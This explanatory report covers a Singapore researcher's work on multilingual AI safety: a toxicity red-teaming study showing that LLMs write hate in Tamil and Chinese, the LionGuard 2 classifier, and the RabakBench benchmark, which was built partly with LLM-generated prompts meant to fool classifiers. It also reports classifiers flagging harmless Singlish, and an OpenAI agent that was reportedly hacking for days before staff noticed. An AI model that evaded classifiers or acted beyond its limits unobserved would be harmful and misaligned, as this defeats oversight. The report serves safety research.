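An LLM that can recognise hate may still write it. Hu, Hee and colleagues (2025), in *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, tested this with SGToxicGuard, a dataset they built from the hateful sentences in HateCheck and SGHateCheck. Lee was the last author, and Preslav Nakov of the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence was a co-author. Red-teaming means testing a model with inputs chosen to provoke harmful output. The researchers used three tasks, in English, Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil:

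- **Conversation.** The model replies to someone who has just made a hateful remark.
- **Question answering.** The model fills a blank in a hateful sentence by choosing a social group or "I am not sure".
- **Tweet writing.** The model turns a hateful statement into an engaging post.

They ran the conversation and tweet tasks under two main conditions. In one, the prompt contained no examples. In the other, it included two examples of the hateful output that a safe model should avoid. The table shows how often each of the six models gave a hateful reply in the conversation task:

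| Model | English, no examples | Tamil, no examples | English, two examples | Tamil, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION | 0.31% | 0.11% | 8.78% | 58.42% |
| SeaLLM | 2.89% | 14.64% | 2.26% | 19.29% |
| Mistral | 0.22% | 7.86% | 0.74% | 11.12% |
| Qwen | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.12% | 22.72% |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.35% | 3.96% | 3.74% | 14.38% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.00% | 0.37% | 0.00% | 0.53% |

SeaLLM and SEA-LION were the two models built for Southeast Asian languages. SEA-LION appeared very safe in Tamil but less safe once it was given the examples, so fluency in a language does not guarantee safety in it.

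The tweet task was harder for the models. Even without examples, GPT-4o mini wrote hateful tweets in 44.95% of Tamil cases, against 1.52% of English ones. Llama 3.1 did so in 75.33% of Chinese cases. The gap with English is more likely due to developers doing most of their safety training in English than to a shortage of text. Chinese has plenty of training data, so a shortage can't fully explain the gap.

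The question-answering results need more caution because the racial groups come first in the paper's sample list of options, and language models often favour early options. Mistral chose a racial group for 98.9% of the Singlish sentences, which Hu and colleagues interpreted as strong racial bias, but some of that apparent bias may come from the order of the options.

GPT-4o mini was one of the models tested, and it also judged whether replies and tweets were hateful. The researchers labelled 400 randomly chosen items themselves, and its judgments matched theirs on 93.25%. That is accurate enough to trust a result like 58.42%, but not a difference between 0.1% and 0.4%. GPT-4o mini may also have judged its own answers too leniently, so its very low rates are the least certain in the table.

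More examples also changed the results. With five, GPT-4o mini gave hateful replies in 34.9% of Tamil conversations and 52.05% of Chinese ones, so its safeguards were weaker than the main results suggest. SEA-LION's rate in Chinese varied oddly, from 61.52% with two examples to zero with three and 80.92% with five. The zero probably reflects a technical fault or unusable answers.

### Newer models

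Developers have since replaced all six models, so these rates are weak evidence about current chatbots, but the gap between languages has persisted. In December 2025, *SEA-SafeguardBench* reported on 20 models used as safeguards for LLMs. On general prompts, they scored an average of 5.7 points lower in Southeast Asian languages than in English, on a 100-point measure that combines precision and recall across all alarm thresholds. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest.

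The gap varied a lot between models. Meta's safeguard, Llama Guard 4, scored 92.6 in English but 84.6 in the region's languages, while a newer, larger version of SEA-LION scored 90.9 and 88.5. This is encouraging for SEA-LION, although recognising a harmful prompt is a different skill from refusing to write something hateful.

Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 papers for *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and also found that safety training in English does not carry over reliably to other languages. They attribute this partly to uneven training data and a lack of native speakers' judgments about which answers are acceptable. Many of the studies tested older models, so the size of the gap in the best models of late 2026 is uncertain.

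## Safety work with the Singapore government and public views on online harm

Lee has also worked on the gap between English and Singapore's other languages as a Smart Nation fellow at GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services. He works there with public agencies to make their use of AI safer, according to a biography on the site of the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln. The fellowship lasts 3 to 12 months, according to GovTech's *Smart Nation Fellowship Programme*. Lee's exact dates are unclear, but two papers from 2025 list him at both GovTech and SUTD. One introduced LionGuard 2, a moderation classifier, and the other introduced RabakBench, a test for such classifiers.

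Lee is listed last on both papers, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. Leanne Tan and Gabriel Chua of GovTech are listed first and second, and Ziyu Ge of SUTD third, so Lee probably did more supervising than building. He also co-wrote *Safe at the Margins* (2025), about safety training for Singlish, with Jessica Foo and Shaun Khoo of GovTech.

Outside government, Lee's OSCAR network aims to design solutions to many kinds of online harm, according to IPIE. IPIE's profile of Lee does not include his role in the panel.

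### How LionGuard 2 labels a text

Foo and Khoo built the first LionGuard without Lee. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) gives a good example of why Singapore needed its own classifier. Some Singaporeans use "ceca", the initials of a trade agreement with India, as a slur for Indian nationals. A classifier trained on American posts probably had no examples of the word to learn from.

The first version was for Singlish. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, extended it to Chinese, Malay and, less successfully, Tamil. The new version has six categories of harm, four of them with two levels of severity:

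| Category | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Discriminatory | Hate speech |
| Sexual | Unsuitable for minors | Unsuitable for all ages |
| Self-harm | Thoughts of self-harm | Self-harm or suicide |
| Other misconduct | Not socially acceptable | Illegal |
| Insults | No levels | No levels |
| Physical violence | No levels | No levels |

A text can belong to several categories or to none. LionGuard 2 processes it in three steps:

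1. **Turning the text into numbers.** An OpenAI model converts the whole text into an embedding of 3,072 numbers.
2. **Scoring each category.** A small neural network calculates *p*₁, the probability that the text reaches at least Level 1, and *p*₂, the probability that it reaches Level 2. Because hate speech is also discriminatory, *p*₂ can never be higher than *p*₁.
3. **Deciding.** A separate output gives the probability that the text is unsafe overall. The classifier flags the text if this is above 0.5.

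If a remark about foreigners gets a *p*₁ of 0.8 and a *p*₂ of 0.3 in the hateful category, it counts as discriminatory but not as hate speech at a cut-off of 0.5. The overall label and the category labels disagree for about 4% of texts, so a text can be labelled unsafe without belonging to any category.

Only the small network needs training, which takes about a minute on an ordinary processor. In a pilot test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, a much larger model from Meta. That took 16 hours on a high-end graphics chip and raised the F1 score on Singlish from 85.8 to 89.8 out of 100. For an agency that has to keep up with new slang, the four-point gain may not be worth the extra time and cost.

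### Training on local language

The training set has 26,207 texts, of which 20,333 are comments from Singaporean forums. GPT-4o mini rewrote another 2,098 comments as questions to a chatbot. For instance, "your advice is garbage" became "how I scold my colleague for his trash advice?" The rest came from public English datasets.

The researchers chose three LLMs from six candidates by comparing the candidates' labels with those of six human annotators. The three LLMs then labelled all the texts, and the researchers discarded those on which the LLMs disagreed.

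Training on the local comments alone gave an average F1 score of 80.3, compared with 45.3 for the English datasets alone and 81.5 for both together. A version trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 on RabakBench's Tamil texts, but adding Malay and Tamil translations by GPT-4o mini lowered this to 23.1. Tan and colleagues suspected that the translations had lost the abusive content or missed the context.

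They therefore left out all translated text. LionGuard 2 can still handle Chinese and Malay because OpenAI's model tends to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, whatever the language.

### How RabakBench tests a classifier

"Rabak" is Singaporean slang for extreme. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, built RabakBench in three stages:

1. **Finding hard cases.** The researchers collected Singlish forum comments and rewrote some as chatbot queries. They also had one LLM write prompts to trick existing classifiers into errors, while another analysed the results to improve the next attempt. A human reviewer removed prompts that made no sense or did not fit local usage.
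2. **Labelling.** The three LLMs that labelled LionGuard 2's training data voted on each category, and the majority decided. Their agreement with human annotators averaged 0.70 on Cohen's kappa, another measure with a maximum of 1.
3. **Translating.** Language professionals agreed on 20 good translations each for Chinese, Malay and Tamil. GPT-4o mini then translated the whole set, using the most relevant of these as examples. This was meant to stop it from toning down the abuse, as translation models often do.

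The result is 1,341 texts in each of four languages, or 5,364 in total. When language experts rated a sample on a scale of 1 to 5, the Chinese and Malay translations came within 0.2 points of human-checked ones. The quality of the Tamil translations is less certain, so some of the low classifier scores on Tamil may reflect bad translations. But one classifier scored 83.3 on the Tamil texts, so the translations can't all be bad.

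Chua and colleagues tested 13 classifiers. The average F1 score over the four languages ranged from 21.5 for Amazon's AWS Bedrock Guardrails to 82.3 for Qwen3Guard, a newer open model. WildGuard, another open model, had averaged 86.1 on English tests but averaged 47.3 here. It scored 78.9 in Singlish, and most of the drop came from the other three languages, including Tamil, where it scored 2.3.

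### How LionGuard 2 compares with general-purpose classifiers

Tan and colleagues compared LionGuard 2 with six other companies' classifiers, five of which appear here. The numbers are F1 scores:

| Classifier | Singaporean comments | RabakBench, Singlish | RabakBench, Tamil | OpenAI's English test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 77.0 | 88.1 | 66.6 | 70.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 54.7 | 64.0 | 7.4 | 77.1 |
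| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 57.1 | 69.6 | Not supported | 77.4 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 53.8 | 66.0 | 48.7 | 70.6 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 36.8 | 62.5 | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 26.5 | 60.6 | 73.0 | 77.5 |

The lead in Singlish is large, but RabakBench favours LionGuard 2 in two ways. First, the same three LLMs labelled its training data and the test, so it had already learned the test's labelling standard. Second, about a fifth of the Singlish texts came from attempts to trick existing classifiers, including OpenAI's, Amazon's and Azure's, but not LionGuard 2. The second advantage can't explain the whole gap, because Google's classifier was not a target either and did no better than the others.

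RabakBench also does little to penalise false alarms. About 76.6% of its texts are unsafe, so a classifier that flagged everything would have 76.6% precision, 100% recall and an F1 score of about 87. That is higher than the average score of any of the 13 classifiers, and only a point below LionGuard 2's score in Singlish.

The first column is better evidence that LionGuard 2 can distinguish safe comments from unsafe ones. Its training data was 87% safe, and if the test comments had a similar mix, a classifier that flagged every comment would score only 23. Native speakers wrote 391 cases to test the classifiers, and LionGuard 2 beat its closest rival by 2.4 points in Chinese and 8.3 in Malay. However, all six rivals did better than LionGuard 2 on OpenAI's English test.

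Newer general-purpose models have mostly caught up with LionGuard 2. It averages 80.2 on RabakBench across the four languages, compared with 82.3 for Qwen3Guard and 81.7 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. LionGuard 2 still has the advantage of being small and leads in Singlish by about six points, but it trails Qwen3Guard in Tamil by almost 17.

GovTech offers LionGuard 2 to other agencies through AI Guardian, a government platform. Developers can use the model to screen a chatbot's inputs or outputs, or to test an application for unsafe output. Only internal government applications can use the service, though researchers can download the model.

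### The risk of blocking ordinary speech

Critics of automated moderation object that it removes harmless speech, particularly from people who do not write standard English. Chua and colleagues give the example of "jump down MRT track", a phrase about Singapore's metro that Singlish speakers use to express frustration. Most of the classifiers they tested treated it as a serious sign of self-harm. They warn that if this happens often, people may have to give up Singlish to be understood.

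They respond by training classifiers on local language. This should help with familiar expressions, but the test scores are weak evidence that it does. Two of the four English tests that the LionGuard 2 paper uses besides RabakBench contain only unsafe prompts, so they can't detect false alarms. Counting how many harmless Singlish comments LionGuard 2 flags would be more useful than another F1 score.

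Local data also can't determine what should count as harmful. "Not socially acceptable" is a broad category for a government tool, and reasonable people will disagree about what belongs in it. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments are subjective and recommend human oversight where the stakes are high. In his slides for TikTok, Lee listed cultural bias among annotators as an open problem and put a question mark after "Unified hate speech taxonomy".

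The objection is weaker against LionGuard 2's current use than against social media moderation. A false alarm in a government chatbot may leave someone without an answer, which matters, but it does not delete what they have said in public.

### What Lee has asked of platforms and governments

Lee's public recommendations have become more specific over time. On 21 April 2023 he gave a talk on deepfakes, *Generative AI Safety and Information Trustworthiness* (Lee, 2023), and listed eight tools that let ordinary people make them. A week later he wrote about children in SUTD's *Child Safety on Social Media* (2023), after a US congressional hearing on TikTok. He described cyberbullying and viral challenges such as swallowing laundry detergent. He wrote that platforms should be more proactive in removing harmful content and that governments should do more to hold them accountable, but he gave few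 details of how.

In his talk at TikTok on 13 December 2024, he had a request for each group:

- **Governments** should pass clear online safety laws and share what works with other Southeast Asian countries.
- **Platforms** should invest in AI moderation suited to the region.
- **NGOs** should run campaigns about the effects of hate speech.
- **Academics** should study how hate speech changes and what it does to society, and give the other groups evidence to act on.

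He also told researchers to "go beyond detection" and think about prevention and intervention. His own work had mostly produced detectors and tests for them.

*Online Trust and Safety* (McLoughlin, Soon and colleagues, 2026), a book Lee co-edited, covers safe design and response to harm as well as detection. According to Routledge, its chapters include one on teaching children about online safety through stories and another on preventing radicalisation in Southeast Asia.

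According to SUTD, Lee spoke to the broadcaster CNA on 1 April 2026 about how social media platforms had improved between 2024 and 2025. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), Singapore's online safety regulator, had just reviewed six platforms for its *Online Safety Assessment Report 2025*: Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X, YouTube and HardwareZone, a local forum that also supplied comments for the first LionGuard. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, said IMDA had found serious weaknesses.

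Lee cited the regulator's figures that August in a Straits Times article, *There must be a point to age checks online* (Lee, 2026). Singapore lets platforms that meet child safety standards keep users under 18 and can block platforms that don't, whereas Australia requires major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts. Lee argued that Singapore's approach works only if someone can check how safe the platforms are. He pointed out that the share of user reports TikTok acted on had fallen from 39% to 25% in a year. Cases of child sexual exploitation material linked to Singapore had risen on X from 33 to 73, although better detection could explain part of that increase.

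Lee wanted platforms to assess the risks of a feature before launching it, limit contact from unknown adults, and submit to independent audits. He also wanted teenagers to help design safety tools. He gave the example of a teenager whose classmates mock them through comments, edited images and private messages. A reporting form may require the teenager to classify this as harassment, impersonation or abusive content. They may not know which to choose, or may not realise that they can report several incidents together. Young testers could spot this problem early and suggest a way to report a pattern of behaviour.

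Lee argued that safety can also be good for business. X's UK revenue fell by nearly 60% between 2023 and 2024, which the company blamed mainly on advertisers' concerns, including about content moderation. But he accepted that users find it hard to leave a platform where their friends are, so market pressure is not enough and regulation is still necessary.

### Views on dependence and AI agents

Two other Straits Times articles from 2026 deal with advanced AI. In June, Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a US government order barred foreign nationals from using them. In *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, Lee (2026) treated the suspension as a warning. He wanted important services to have a backup model and human staff who could take over, so that losing a model would slow a service rather than stop it. He did not think Singapore had to build its own frontier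 models, but he called for more support for open regional models such as SEA-LION and for foreign AI companies to train local engineers and safety evaluators.

LionGuard 2 has the kind of dependence he described, because every text must go through OpenAI's embedding model. When Tan and colleagues tried the classifier with other embeddings, its F1 score on Singlish fell from 88.1 to 61.4 with the best open one. Retraining the small network is quick, but another embedding model that works as well may be hard to find.

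Lee's second article, written with Brian Lim, chief executive of Wisma AI, appeared on 27 August. It followed reports that an OpenAI agent had been hacking for days before company officials noticed. The byline listed Lee as an incoming Canada research chair in human-centred AI and associate professor at the University of British Columbia, so he seems to be leaving SUTD.

In *A ‘human in the loop’ isn’t enough when AI starts acting* (The Straits Times, 2026), Lee and Lim argued that human approval can become a formality. An employee can properly review 10 AI decisions a day but not 10,000, and someone who receives hundreds of requests will eventually approve them without thinking. They suggested requiring approval only for decisions that matter, so an AI assistant might spend $20 on stationery without asking but would need approval to spend $20,000.

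For everything else, they wanted people to oversee the system as a whole. Nobody can approve every turn a self-driving car makes, but people can decide where it may drive, how to test it and what happens when it fails. They also wanted the people in charge to have clear authority to shut the AI down and training that included practice on cases where it was wrong. The article does not discuss catastrophic risk.

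The OpenAI incident is a difficult case for this proposal because limits on a system are of little use if nobody notices when it breaks them. Lee and Lim recognised this and called for ways to detect and contain such failures. For example, if a medical AI started behaving strangely, the hospital could take it offline, send its cases back to doctors and review its recent decisions before using it again.
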